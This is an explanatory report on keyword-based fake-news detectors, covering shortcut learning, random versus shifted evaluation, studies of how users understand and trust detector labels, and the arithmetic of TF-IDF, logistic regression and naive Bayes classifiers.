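# Keyword-based fake-news detectors and shortcut learning: what users expect and what the systems rely on

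## What these detectors are and what a shortcut is

A fake-news detector is a program that takes a headline, a post or an article and outputs "fake" or "real", usually with a score. Researchers and platforms build them because checking by hand is slow. Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021) report in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* that checking a single claim takes several hours or even days.

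To find out whether the invented headline "Mayor ADMITS city never tested the water" is true, someone would have to check laboratory records, council minutes and what the mayor actually said. A program can judge whether it resembles headlines already labelled fake from the text alone, using the capital letters and the word "admits". The program can be very good at this without having any evidence about whether the headline is true. The output is "fake" in either case, so a user cannot tell from it whether the program assessed the headline's truth or only its resemblance to other headlines.

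The first question is about veracity, which is whether the claims in a text are true, as distinct from who published the text or how its author wrote it. "Fake" is a looser word, and Thorne and Vlachos (2018) decline to use the term "fake news" in *Automated Fact Checking* because people apply it to things that have little to do with veracity, such as news organisations on the other political side. Guo and colleagues add that research on fake-news detection sometimes counts satire as fake news. A detector may therefore reproduce its labels perfectly even if those labels don't quite measure veracity.

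### Filters, classifiers and evidence

The simplest system is a keyword filter. A person writes a list of words and the program acts on any text that contains one, so anyone who reads the list knows what the filter will do. According to Northeastern University's *Content Moderation Techniques*, a match on a large platform can trigger a warning to the person posting, a refusal of the post, or a silent flag for human moderators.

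To build a learned classifier, developers collect labeled texts instead of writing a keyword list. A training procedure then adjusts numbers inside the program until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. In the simplest classifiers, each number is a weight on one word. Neural networks have millions of numbers, few of which a person could interpret, and they also use the order and context of words. Both kinds take only the text as input.

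An evidence-based detector checks a claim against outside documents. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard two-stage design. A retrieval module picks the documents most relevant to the claim from a collection. A second module then compares the claim with those documents and outputs one of three labels: supported, refuted, or not enough information. Guo and colleagues prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because these systems seldom assess the evidence itself. Most assume that a source such as Wikipedia is trustworthy and treat veracity as agreement with it. Agreement with a source is a weaker standard than truth, but it depends on more than the wording of the claim.

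(There are also detectors that work from sources and patterns of publication. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) treats these network-based approaches as a separate family.)

This report uses "keyword-based" to describe both keyword filters and learned classifiers. The term is imprecise for a neural network, which does more than count words, but like a keyword filter, the network has only the text to work from. The report focuses mainly on learned classifiers because nobody chose the rules they follow, and even their developers have to run experiments to find out what those rules are.

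### Training data and two sorts of test

A classifier's training data is the set of texts it learns from, and each text has a label, "fake" or "real". Some labels come from a fact-checker who examined the particular claim, and others from someone's judgement of the publisher as a whole.

Developers usually evaluate a classifier with a random split. They shuffle the whole collection, train on one part and test on another. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) does this, using 70% of the articles for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing. If the collection has no duplicates, every test article is new to the classifier, so memorising the training articles does not improve its test score.

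But the test articles come from the same publishers, years and mix of subjects as the training articles. If every fake article in the collection happens to come from sites that use a lot of capital letters, the pattern will appear in both the training and test portions, and a classifier that relies on capital letters will pass the test.

Unlike a random split, a shifted test uses items chosen to differ from the training data in topic, source, period or wording. Verma, for instance, trains on articles filed under some subjects and tests on articles filed under others. *Truth over Tricks* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) goes further and reverses a regularity between training and testing. In the training set, for example, fake items might be mostly gloomy and real ones mostly cheerful, while the test set reverses the pairing. A detector that has learned to flag gloom will then be wrong most of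 the time, even though it would have scored very well on a random split.

### Counting the errors

Both sorts of test produce counts. The ones below are invented, for a detector that processes 1,000 posts of which 100 are fake.

| | Flagged as fake | Passed as real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake posts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Real posts | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are fake, which here is 80 out of 120, or 0.67. Recall is the share of fake items that the detector flags, which here is 80 out of 100, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, or twice their product divided by their sum, which here is 0.73. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two values, so a detector can't get a high F1 from high precision or high recall alone. A program that flagged all 1,000 posts would have a recall of 1, but its precision would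 be 0.10 and its F1 only 0.18.

The base rate is the share of fake items in the stream, here 10%. When it is low, accuracy can make a detector look better than it is. This detector is 94% accurate, but a program that labeled every post real would be 90% accurate without catching any fakes. Base rates also differ between the laboratory and actual use. In the collection that Verma studies, 23,481 articles are labeled fake and 21,417 real, a base rate of 52%. In a stream with a much lower base rate, false alarms would make up a larger share of the items the same detector flags.

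None of these figures shows how the detector reached its outputs. In practice, "fake" in such a table means "labelled fake", so the score also reflects any oddities in the labels.

### Shortcut learning

A cue is a surface feature of a text that a detector can use as evidence for a label. It can be a word, a name, or a broader property of the text. Wan and colleagues, for example, study sentiment, style, topic and perplexity, which measures how predictable a text's wording is to a language model. A cue is not a problem in itself, but a rule that relies on cues is a problem when people mistake it for a better one.

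*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) supplied the definition of a shortcut that Verma draws on, as do Wan and colleagues. A shortcut is a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions, such as real-world use. Geirhos and colleagues arrive at this definition by sorting rules according to the tests they pass, and rules for headlines can be sorted the same way. "Flag every headline that contains the letter e" fails even on the training data. "Flag exactly these 5,000 headlines", where the 5,000 are the fakes in the training data, is perfect on that data but useless on a random split. "Flag headlines with a verb in capitals" is a shortcut because it may well pass the random split, if the fakes in the collection came from sensationalist websites, but then fail on a shifted test full of soberly written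 fakes. A rule that compared each headline with the relevant records would pass both tests, and Geirhos and colleagues call such a rule the intended solution.

A well-measured example of a shortcut comes from medicine. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays pooled from two American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the scans from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The hospital was therefore a strong cue for pneumonia, and a network could detect it from the scans. One trained to identify the hospital was correct more than 99.9% of the time. Zech and colleagues scored their models by the chance that a scan with pneumonia ranks above a scan without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model that ranked scans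 by hospital alone scored 0.861. The network trained on the pooled scans scored 0.931 on new scans from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on scans from a third system, in Indiana.

A drop like that could have many causes, so Zech and colleagues also built training sets with a chosen rate of pneumonia at each hospital. When the rate was 5% at both, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new scans from its own two hospitals. When the rate was 9% at one and 1% at the other, its score on scans from those two hospitals rose, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. This is close to direct evidence that the network was using the hospital a scan came from as a shortcut.

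Geirhos and colleagues retell this as the story of a model that predicted pneumonia without learning much about it, which somewhat understates what the model learned. On scans from Mount Sinai alone, where knowing the hospital is no help, the network trained on pooled scans still scored 0.805, and on NIH scans alone it scored 0.733. It had learned something beyond the hospital's identity, whether signs of disease or some finer cue such as the department that took the scan. The shortcut inflated its score on the pooled scans but did not account for all of it. News detectors may well rely on a similar mixture of cues, and a single score on a random split cannot show how much each contributes.

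Whether a rule counts as a shortcut also depends on what it is used for. Geirhos and colleagues concede that people can differ over what the intended solution is. If a platform wants to find anonymous reposts from one notorious website, a rule that recognises the website's house style is what it needs. The same rule becomes a shortcut when somebody presents its output as a finding about whether an article is true.

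### Why the text is usually not enough

The X-ray network's input showed the lungs, so the intended solution was available to it. A text classifier often lacks the evidence it needs, because that evidence is outside the text. Thorne and Vlachos give the example "Beckham played for Manchester United". This sentence is true of David Beckham, the English footballer, but was false when they wrote of an American football player with the same surname. Wan and colleagues offer "The capital of Greece is Thessaloniki", which is false but has nothing in its tone or style to show it. Some false texts do contain evidence against themselves, for instance when an article's body contradicts its headline, but a competent fabricator avoids that.

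There is a serious argument for judging text by its style, because people write differently when they lie, and programs that measure style have had real success at catching deceptive human writing. In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) accept this and test whether the approach still works when a machine does the writing. In one experiment, they made false versions of *New York Times* articles by deleting some negations and inserting others, so that "did not know" became "did know". They then trained a strong neural detector on examples of both versions. With two such changes per article, the detector was right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With six changes, it was right 65% of the time.

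In another experiment, a language model answered questions about CNN stories, and the detector had to separate the model's false answers from its true ones. It was right 71% of the time, which is better than chance, so style carried some information. But the same kind of detector could tell with high accuracy when a machine had written a single sentence inside a human article. It was much better at detecting who wrote a sentence than whether the sentence was true. Human readers also did poorly with the text alone, and access to outside sources helped them.

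### What a cue is still good for

Cues can still help fact-checkers decide which posts to examine first. Suppose the fact-checkers responsible for the 1,000 posts in the table have time to examine 120 of them. If they choose at random, they can expect to find about 12 fakes. If they examine the 120 posts that the detector flagged, they find 80, even though the detector has not checked whether any of the posts are true. Guo and colleagues point out that newsrooms already triage their work under deadline, and *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) lists finding claims worth checking among the tasks where software can help professionals.

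Facebook used its models in roughly this way. According to Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018), the company found potentially false stories in the United States partly through machine learning based on articles that fact-checkers had already reviewed, along with user reports and comments expressing disbelief. Independent fact-checkers rated the stories, and Facebook then showed those rated false lower in its feed. Meta's *approach to misinformation* lists much the same signals. The April 2025 version of Meta's *How fact-checking works* announced that notes written by users would replace the American fact-checking programme, while fact-checkers stayed in place elsewhere.

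When a detector that responds to sensational wording ranks articles for fact-checkers, it will keep putting calm, well-written fakes at the bottom of the list, where a busy fact-checker never gets to them. If the next version of the detector is trained on the fact-checkers' verdicts, its training data will also contain few calm fakes.

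## What users expect a detector to check

What readers learn from a detector's label depends on their mental model, the term researchers use for a user's belief about how a system reaches its output. Suppose a platform labels the headline "Mayor ADMITS city never tested the water" as "fake". A reader who thinks the program looked up the laboratory records will take the label as a finding about the water, while one who thinks it reacted to the capital letters will take it as a hint and may look the story up.

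Researchers can study a user's mental model of a system by asking the user to describe how it works or to predict its output for a new item, since someone who understands a system should be able to predict it. They can also measure how much the user trusts the system or follows its advice, although people follow advice for many reasons. Mohseni, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection*, used all of these methods with a detector that highlighted keywords for only some users. Their experiment provides direct evidence on whether people lose trust in a detector when they see it working from keywords.

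### The news-sharing experiment

Participants went through a queue of headlines, half of them fake. Each headline had a list of related articles below it that they could open. They could share each story as true, report it as fake, or skip it, and they finished when they had shared 12 stories. For every story they shared, they had to pick at least one article that represented the headline. This rule was meant to get them to look at the articles.

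Most participants also had an AI assistant and could click to see its prediction. The assistant combined four models, which the researchers trained on 4,638 headlines from the fact-checking site Snopes and 30,599 articles they found by searching Google for those headlines.

- The first model took only the headline as input, which was 15 words long on average. It was 72.00% accurate on held-out stories.
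- The second took the headline and the related articles, and produced a weight for each article and each sentence. It was 76.04% accurate.
- The third was a set of decision trees trained to imitate a neural network. It produced separate weights for the headline, the articles and their sources, and was 72.08% accurate.
- The fourth gave more weight to the parts of the articles that were most relevant to the headline.

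Averaging the four models' scores gave the right answer 73.65% of the time. A model given only the headline did almost as well, so the related articles added little.

The researchers split the participants into five groups. One group had no AI. A second saw the AI's prediction and its confidence, with no explanation. A third also saw a heatmap that coloured the words in the headline and articles by attribution, a score meant to show how much each word contributed to the output. Instead of the heatmap, a fourth saw the weight the AI gave each article and its source, along with each article's three most important sentences. The fifth saw all of these explanations.

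Mohseni and colleagues recruited 220 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They excluded 19 who had spent less than ten minutes on the task or had barely used the interface, which left 201. In the queue, one wrong prediction followed every three correct ones, with as many false alarms as misses. Participants didn't know about this pattern, and nobody told them which predictions were wrong. Everyone who had an AI saw one that was 75% accurate, so differences between the groups can't be due to some groups having a better AI.

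### What the participants believed and did

During the last four stories, participants answered a pop-up question about what the AI would predict before they could see its prediction. Afterwards they estimated the AI's accuracy on a slider from 0 to 100% and described its reasoning in their own words. The researchers also calculated how often each participant agreed with the AI.

| What the group saw | Named keywords as the AI's basis | Estimate of the AI's accuracy | Agreement with the AI | Correct guesses of its output |
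|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 17.9% | 53.05% | about 0.70 | between the two figures below |
| Keyword heatmap | 63.5% | 45.55% | 0.51 | 54.65% (lowest) |
| Article and source weights | not reported | 58.70% | about 0.70 | between the two figures given |
| All explanations | 52.8% | 50.38% | about 0.70 | 62.20% (highest) |

People who saw the heatmap mostly understood that words mattered. "I think it looked for certain key words", one participant wrote. They also agreed with the AI much less than each of the other groups did, and all of these differences were statistically significant. In the accuracy estimates, the only significant difference was between the heatmap group and the group that saw article and source weights. The heatmap group's estimate was 7.5 points below that of the group with no explanation, but that gap could be due to chance.

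The explanations helped little with the task itself. Of the stories shared by people who had all the explanations, 75.05% were true, compared with 68.4% for people with no AI, a difference of borderline statistical significance. People who had explanations did not do significantly better than people who had only the AI's prediction.

When participants wrote about what they thought the AI lacked, about a fifth of them in most groups mentioned common sense or human judgment. Of all participants, 27.2% doubted that it could understand context or recognise sarcasm. "I think it can't detect sarcasm satire or parody", one wrote. In the heatmap group, 43.1% complained of problems such as too little information or too few sides of the story, compared with an average of 19.3% in the other groups. These comments suggest that many people wanted an assistant that understood the story, but they don't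 show that people had expected one.

### Did the keywords disappoint an expectation?

Mohseni and colleagues think people in the heatmap group lost trust because they found that the system used only keywords, contrary to their initial expectations. This is plausible, but the experiment did not measure those expectations. The questionnaire before the task asked participants how accurate they would expect a fake-news AI to be, not what they expected it to check. The researchers also did not observe anyone losing trust, since each participant estimated the AI's accuracy only once, at the end. They found that people who had seen the heatmap ended up trusting the AI less than some people who had seen something else.

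The best evidence about expectations comes from the group that saw no explanation. Only 17.9% of them named keywords, about seven of roughly 40 people, so most didn't think of keywords unprompted. This fits the authors' reading. But these people had just spent half an hour with an interface that listed related articles under every headline and gave the AI's confidence for the headline and the articles separately, which might have led them to think of articles. Those who didn't mention keywords may also have had no idea how the AI worked, rather than picturing a program that weighs evidence.

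The results from the group that saw every explanation don't fit the simple claim that keywords destroy trust. These people saw the same kind of heatmap, and more than half of them named keywords, yet they agreed with the AI about 70% of the time, like the people who had seen no heatmap. So learning that keywords matter was not enough to put people off. The authors' interpretation still holds if people objected to the AI using only keywords. People with all the explanations could see that articles and sources counted too, whereas people with the heatmap alone saw only coloured words. Perhaps users accept keywords as one factor and object when they can't see any others. This narrower claim fits the data better.

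Agreement may also have been low because some participants didn't open the AI's predictions. Mohseni and colleagues counted the stories on which a participant opened the prediction and agreed with it, then divided by all the stories the participant had shared or reported. An unopened prediction therefore lowers the agreement rate as much as a rejected one. People with all the explanations opened the prediction for 95% of these stories, and the heatmap group used the assistant significantly less. Some of the difference between 0.51 and 0.70 may therefore come from people who had stopped opening the predictions. They may have stopped because they thought keywords were a poor basis for a verdict, because the coloured words made no sense to them, or because they were bored. Mohseni and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations may have been nonsensical to users.

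If disappointment about keywords was the cause, an explanation without keywords should not have the same effect. *Reliability Matters* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports three online experiments in which a total of 2,692 participants rated 24 news items about COVID-19. Every fake item carried a warning that an AI system disputed it. Some participants saw only this warning, and others also saw a bar chart with scores for the item's content, its source and the comments under it. Most people would probably consider these sensible things to check, yet participants who saw the charts trusted the AI less in all three experiments. In the first, their average trust on a seven-point scale was 5.23, compared with 5.51 for those who saw only the warning. In the other two, the differences ranged from about 0.3 to 0.5 points.

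This weakens the idea that keywords in particular are to blame, but the charts were also flawed. The AI was hypothetical, and the researchers made up the scores so that the three factors never all agreed. On the charts that rated credibility, each fake item looked credible on one factor and not on the other two. The second and third experiments also had charts that rated falsity. These used the same numbers, so each fake item looked false on one factor and credible on the other two. A participant might see a warning that a story was false above a bar rating its source as highly credible, which could lower anyone's trust. Seo and colleagues also suggest that people used the three factors to look for fakes the AI had missed, and in the first experiment the charts made participants more doubtful about real news.

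Other studies have also found that explanations do little to increase trust or agreement. *Do Explanations Increase the Effectiveness of AI-Crowd Generated Fake News Warnings?* (Epstein, Foppiani and colleagues, 2022) found no increase in self-reported trust, but some evidence that participants thought the explained warnings more informative. *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking?* (2023), an experiment with 180 people, found that explanations had limited effects on whether users agreed with an automated fact-checker, and that people were divided over whether they liked the explanations. Lower trust after an explanation is thus not unique to keyword heatmaps. The large drop in agreement in the heatmap group still needs explaining, and unmet expectations remain one possible reason.

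### Too much trust or too little

On average, no group in the experiment by Mohseni and colleagues overrated the AI, although the paper's title refers to preventing overtrust. The AI was right 75% of the time, but the highest average estimate of its accuracy was 58.70%. The heatmap group's average estimate was 45.55%, lower than the 50% expected from tossing a coin on a queue where half the stories are fake. By this measure, people already trusted the AI too little, and the heatmap may have lowered their trust further.

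Participants' own mistakes can explain part of the shortfall. Nobody told them which predictions were right, so they could only compare the AI's verdicts with their own. Suppose a person judges 70% of the stories correctly, which is close to what people managed without an AI, and their mistakes are independent of the AI's. They and the AI will both be right on 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5% of the stories and both wrong on 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5%, so they will agree on 60%. If they assumed that their own verdicts were always correct, they would conclude that the AI was 60% accurate, which is near the estimate from the group that saw article and source weights. The heatmap group's estimate is well below 60%, so their own mistakes probably don't account for the whole gap.

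The heatmap group's estimate of 45.55% was too low, because participants were using the slider to rate how accurate the AI had been, and it had been 75% accurate. But that accuracy was measured on one particular queue. Someone who learns that a detector relies on keywords has good reason to expect it to do worse on stories with different wording, as shifted tests are designed to reveal. It could be sensible to trust such a detector less than its record so far would justify.

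An average agreement rate can also hide overtrust in particular cases. An explanation that prevents overtrust should lead people to reject more of the AI's wrong predictions while still accepting most of the right ones. Tafur and Sarkar (2023), in *User Perceptions of Automatic Fake News Detection*, showed 40 people the output of a simulated detector that was 70% accurate. Participants agreed with it 72.5% of the time, a rate similar to that of most groups with an AI in the earlier experiment. But Tafur and Sarkar also reported agreement separately for right and wrong outputs, and found that people followed many of the wrong ones. Mohseni and colleagues give only the overall rate, so an agreement rate of 0.51 could mean that the heatmap helped people spot the AI's mistakes, or that it made them ignore good and bad advice alike.

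According to the preprint's abstract, participants adjusted their trust for the limitations of the model. In the published version, which has the same title, Mohseni, Yang and colleagues (2021) write a little more carefully that participants adjusted it to "their perceptions of model limitations". The evidence supports the second wording, because participants could have been mistaken about the model's limitations.

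### Describing a detector and predicting it

People who saw the heatmap were the worst at guessing what the AI would predict, which suggests that it did not give them a good understanding of the AI. They guessed correctly 54.65% of the time, compared with 62.20% for people who had all the explanations. Neither figure differed significantly from that of the group with no explanation, so there is no good evidence that any of the explanations helped people predict the AI.

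Even 62.20% is only slightly better than someone could score without knowing anything about how the AI worked. The person in the earlier calculation, who judges 70% of stories correctly, would be right about 60% of the time if they judged each story themselves and guessed that the AI would agree. The test was also coarse, because each participant answered only four of these questions. One participant wrote that they had thought they understood the system, but believed they had got only one of the four right, "so maybe I didn't understand anything that well".

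It makes sense that someone could describe the system correctly and still fail to predict its output. A heatmap marks the words that mattered in headlines the AI has already processed. Knowing that "admits" mattered in one headline doesn't help much with a new headline that contains none of the same words. Predicting the output would require knowing what weight the model gives to thousands of words and how it combines them.

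Users may also understand the AI less well than their descriptions suggest. In the group that saw article and source weights, 62.0% said that related articles and their sources were important to the AI, compared with 31.7% in the heatmap group. Each group mostly described what its own screen had displayed, so the screen's design largely determined the answers.

Some answers went beyond what was on the screen. One participant who saw the article and source weights thought the AI was trying "to pull related articles from the web to prove or disprove the headline". An evidence-based detector would do that, but this one didn't. The researchers trained their models to reproduce the Snopes label and gave every article the same label as its headline, so an article debunking a false rumour would have been labelled fake. The models had no separate step for checking whether an article supported or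 contradicted the headline. Yet the people who saw this display gave the AI the highest ratings for accuracy. A display that looks like evidence-checking may well lead users to trust a detector more than they should, though one comparison in one experiment isn't enough to establish that.

People who were better at predicting the AI also tended to think it was more accurate and to agree with it more often. The correlations are weak (0.21 and 0.28), and they might only reflect people who assumed that the AI thought as they did. But the correlations should have been negative if people had trusted the AI less because they understood it better.

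### What other studies have asked

The obvious way to find out what users expect is to ask them, before they have used a detector, what they think it checks, but studies that do this are hard to find. In 2023, Tafur and Sarkar called the user's side of fake-news detection "under-explored" and left their own participants' reasoning for future work. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) reported that little was known about how people respond to fact-checks written by language models. Most of the related research, before and after 2023, addresses similar but different questions.

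In several studies, researchers asked people what they think of automated labels, but not how they think the labels are produced. In *Understanding Effects of Algorithmic vs. Community Label on Perceived Accuracy*, Jia and colleagues (2022) showed 1,677 liberal or conservative Americans a set of posts, some with a label saying that an algorithm, other users or professional fact-checkers disputed their accuracy. Participants rated the algorithm's labels as more objective and less politically biased than those from other users, and conservatives also rated them above those from fact-checkers on both counts. Jia and colleagues connect this to the "machine heuristic", a tendency to assume that machines are more objective than people. However, anyone who held the cursor over the algorithm's label read that fact-checkers had helped to develop the algorithm, so some participants may have been giving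 it credit for the fact-checkers' work.

In *Journalistic interventions matter*, Jia and Lee (2024) surveyed 1,003 American adults, who rated the effectiveness of labels from fact-checkers at 4.24 on a seven-point scale and labels from algorithms at 4.02. The gap is small but statistically significant. The ratings don't show whether respondents thought the algorithms checked facts badly or didn't check them at all.

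Sangwan and Mäkitalo (2025), in *Context, Credibility, and Control*, surveyed 32 people about what they want from tools for dealing with misinformation. The most popular feature was access to alternative sources, which 84.4% rated among the most helpful. Yet 46.9% preferred a plain true-or-false label, while 40.6% preferred AI reasoning with context and other perspectives. With so few respondents, a difference this small means little. People can also want a detector to consult sources without believing that current ones do. *Show Me the Work* (2025) asks professional fact-checkers what an explanation of automated fact-checking should contain, but they know far more about checking than the average reader.

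Research on general AI tools comes closer to showing how people think a system gets its answers. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), many respondents wanted to know where generative AI gets its information. One thought it came from Reddit and other online forums "where anyone can say anything". This person assumed that the AI looks things up, but in unreliable places. If people think about fake-news detectors in the same way, they will worry about which sources a detector uses and never suspect that it uses none. No study of detectors seems to have tested this, but suitable methods exist. For *Content Moderation Folk Theories And Perceptions of Platform Spirit*, Mayworm, DeVito and colleagues interviewed 24 marginalised social media users about their theories of how platforms moderate content.

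How people judge news themselves does not reliably show what they expect of a detector. Spezzano, Shrestha and colleagues (2021), in *That's Fake News!*, asked 175 students to decide whether articles were real or fake and explain why. The students were right 62% of the time when they saw the headline and image, and 53% when they saw only an excerpt from the text. Many judged by the image, and how professional it looked was a useful guide. These are surface cues, much like the ones a text classifier learns. People who rely on such cues may still object when a machine does, either because they hold machines to a higher standard or don't notice that they do the same.

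People also use labels to judge things the labels don't describe. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) tested labels that marked images as AI-generated. Such a label describes only how an image was made, and a true news story can have an AI-generated image. But participants used the labels to decide whether the claims in the posts were true. They became better at rejecting false claims with labelled images, but they also believed true claims less when the image had a label. They were also more easily misled by false posts with human-made images, which had no label. If people draw conclusions about truth from a label that only describes an image, they are at least as likely to do so from a label that reads "fake".

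## How a classifier turns words into a verdict

The simplest learned classifiers add up a number for each word in the text. The number is positive if the word counts towards "fake" and negative if it counts towards "real", and the total determines the output.

### From words to numbers

Verma's program is typical. It puts the text in lower case, replaces almost everything except letters with spaces, and splits the result into words. It drops very common words such as "the" and counts how often each remaining word and each pair of neighbouring words occurs. The vocabulary has 50,000 entries, and an average article contains about 190 of them.

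This step removes the capitals in "Mayor ADMITS", so this classifier could react only to the word itself. It also discards word order, except within the pairs. A classifier that counted only single words could not tell "Mayor sues newspaper" from "Newspaper sues mayor", which is why people call this kind of input a bag of words.

The program then gives each word in each article a value, using a formula called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). There are several versions. Verma's is

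TF-IDF = (1 + ln *tf*) × (1 + ln((1 + *N*) / (1 + *df*)))

where *tf* is the number of times the word occurs in the article, *N* is the number of training articles, and *df* is the number of training articles that contain the word. A word that is absent from the article gets a value of 0. The first factor limits the effect of repetition, so a word that occurs ten times gets a factor of 3.3, not 10. The second factor favours rare words. With Verma's 27,177 training articles, it is 9.4 for a word found in five of them and 1.7 for a word found in half of them. Finally, the program scales each article's values so that their squares add up to 1, which stops long articles from getting large totals just because they are long.

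The program hasn't used the labels yet. A high TF-IDF value means that a word is distinctive of an article, but it doesn't indicate whether the word is associated with fake news.

### From numbers to a probability

Logistic regression, one of the standard linear classifiers, multiplies each word's value *x* by a learned weight *w* and adds up the results, along with a constant *b*:

*z* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

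The total can be any number, so the logistic formula converts it to a probability between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A total of 0 becomes 0.5, a total of 2 becomes 0.88, and a total of −2 becomes 0.12. The detector then compares *p* with a threshold, usually 0.5, and outputs "fake" if *p* is higher. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but normally produces more false alarms.

At best, *p* is the probability that an article with these words would have the label "fake" in a collection like the training data. Users can easily mistake it for the probability that the article is false.

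### How training sets the weights

Training starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts them to make a total penalty as small as possible. The penalty for each training article is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11, while a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, so confident mistakes add a lot to the total. The program also adds a penalty for large weights, which makes the classifier less likely to rely heavily on a word that occurs in only a few articles.

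One common training method adjusts the word weights in many small steps. If an article labelled fake contains "video" and the classifier gives it only a 0.3 probability of being fake, the next step raises the weight of every word in that article, including "video". If an article labelled real gets too high a probability, the step lowers the weights of its words. Over many steps, a word found mostly in fake articles ends up with a positive weight, while the increases and decreases roughly cancel for a word equally common in both classes, leaving its weight near zero.

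Naive Bayes, an older method, sets its weights by counting. In its simplest form, the program finds the share of fake texts and the share of real texts that contain each word, and uses their ratio as the word's evidence. The method is called naive because it treats words as independent within each class. If "video" and "watch" nearly always occur together, naive Bayes counts much the same evidence twice. Logistic regression sets all the weights jointly, so it can divide the weight between the two words.

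### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that half of the training headlines are fake, and that only three words matter:

| Word | Fake headlines containing it | Real headlines containing it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 20% | 1% | 20 |
| Says | 2% | 20% | 0.1 |
| Senate | 5% | 10% | 0.5 |

To keep the arithmetic short, the calculation uses only the example words that appear in the headline. The classes are equal in size, so the odds that a headline is fake start at 1 to 1. Naive Bayes then multiplies the odds by the ratio for each of these words.

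The true headline "Video: Senate passes budget" has odds of 20 × 0.5 = 10 to 1 of being fake, a probability of 10/11, or about 0.91. The false headline "Senate has abolished the Supreme Court, minister says" has odds of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 to 1, a probability of 0.05/1.05, or about 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags the true headline and passes the false one, with high confidence in both cases.

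This is the same calculation as in logistic regression, because multiplying ratios is equivalent to adding their logarithms. The logarithms of 20 and 0.5 are 3.00 and −0.69, which add up to about 2.3. The logistic formula converts that sum to 0.91.

The headline "Senate has passed the budget, minister says" would also get 0.05, although it describes a different event. A real classifier would give "abolished" a weight too, but that weight would depend on how often fake and real headlines had used the word, not on whether the court still existed.

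The output also depends on the assumption that half of all headlines are fake. If the developer knew that only 10% were fake, the odds would start at 1 to 9, and the headline about the budget would end up with odds of 10 to 9, or a 0.53 probability of being fake. The words in this example are more realistic than the numbers, since in Verma's classifier "video" was among the strongest evidence for "fake" and "said" among the strongest for "real".

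### Why training does not favour veracity

Imagine a training collection in which every fake headline is false and contains "video", and every real headline is true and doesn't contain it. One rule flags headlines that contain "video". Another flags headlines whose claims are false. Both rules match every label, so both have a training error of zero. Training compares outputs with labels and nothing else, so the error gives it no reason to choose the rule about veracity. (How such regularities get into real collections is a separate matter, but labels that come from the publisher can make a cue predict the labels even better than the truth does.)

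When two features predict the training labels equally well, a classifier usually relies on the one it can more easily extract from its input. Logistic regression on word counts can implement the rule about "video" with one large weight, but its inputs don't include whether the Senate abolished a court.

Neural networks can compute more complicated features, so it is less clear which features they rely on. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image networks on coloured shapes where colour and shape predicted the label equally well. Colour was much easier to read from the networks' internal activity than shape was, as it had been before training. In another experiment, the inputs were strings of ones and zeros with an easy feature and a hard one, and the hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. In some cases, the easy feature suppressed the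 networks' representation of the hard one, even though the easy feature predicted the label less reliably.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports a more extreme result, also on synthetic data. Several types of network fell to chance performance when the researchers scrambled the simplest feature, but still performed perfectly when they scrambled all the others. The networks had therefore used only the simplest feature.

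*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates how well a feature predicts the label from how available it is to the network, and finds that a network can favor a more available feature over a more predictive one. Its mathematical analysis finds this bias in a simple nonlinear network but not in a linear one. Logistic regression is linear, so it relies on words because they are its only input, not because of this bias. Predictiveness and availability may also be linked in practice, since *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured higher availability for shortcuts that correlated more strongly with the true label.

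These experiments used images and artificial data, not news, and the right training data can counteract the tendency they show. If some real headlines in the training data contained "video", the rule about "video" would misclassify them, and training would then favor a better rule if the classifier could extract one.

### What changes with a transformer

Most recent text classifiers are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits text into words and pieces of words and represents each one as a list of numbers. It then repeatedly updates each list using the lists for the other words, so the numbers for "Senate" depend on context, such as whether the Senate is abolishing a court or a court is overruling the Senate. The last step is often still a linear classifier, as in the detector that Schuster and colleagues tested, which turns the final list of numbers into a verdict.

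Developers rarely train a transformer from scratch on fake news. According to *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020), the standard recipe is to take a network already trained on a large amount of unlabelled text and then fine-tune it, which means training it briefly on labelled examples. Fine-tuning mainly changes the top few layers, so what the network can already extract matters a great deal. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) cites Lovering and colleagues, who could predict a feature's influence on a model's decisions from how extractable it was after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data gave for it.

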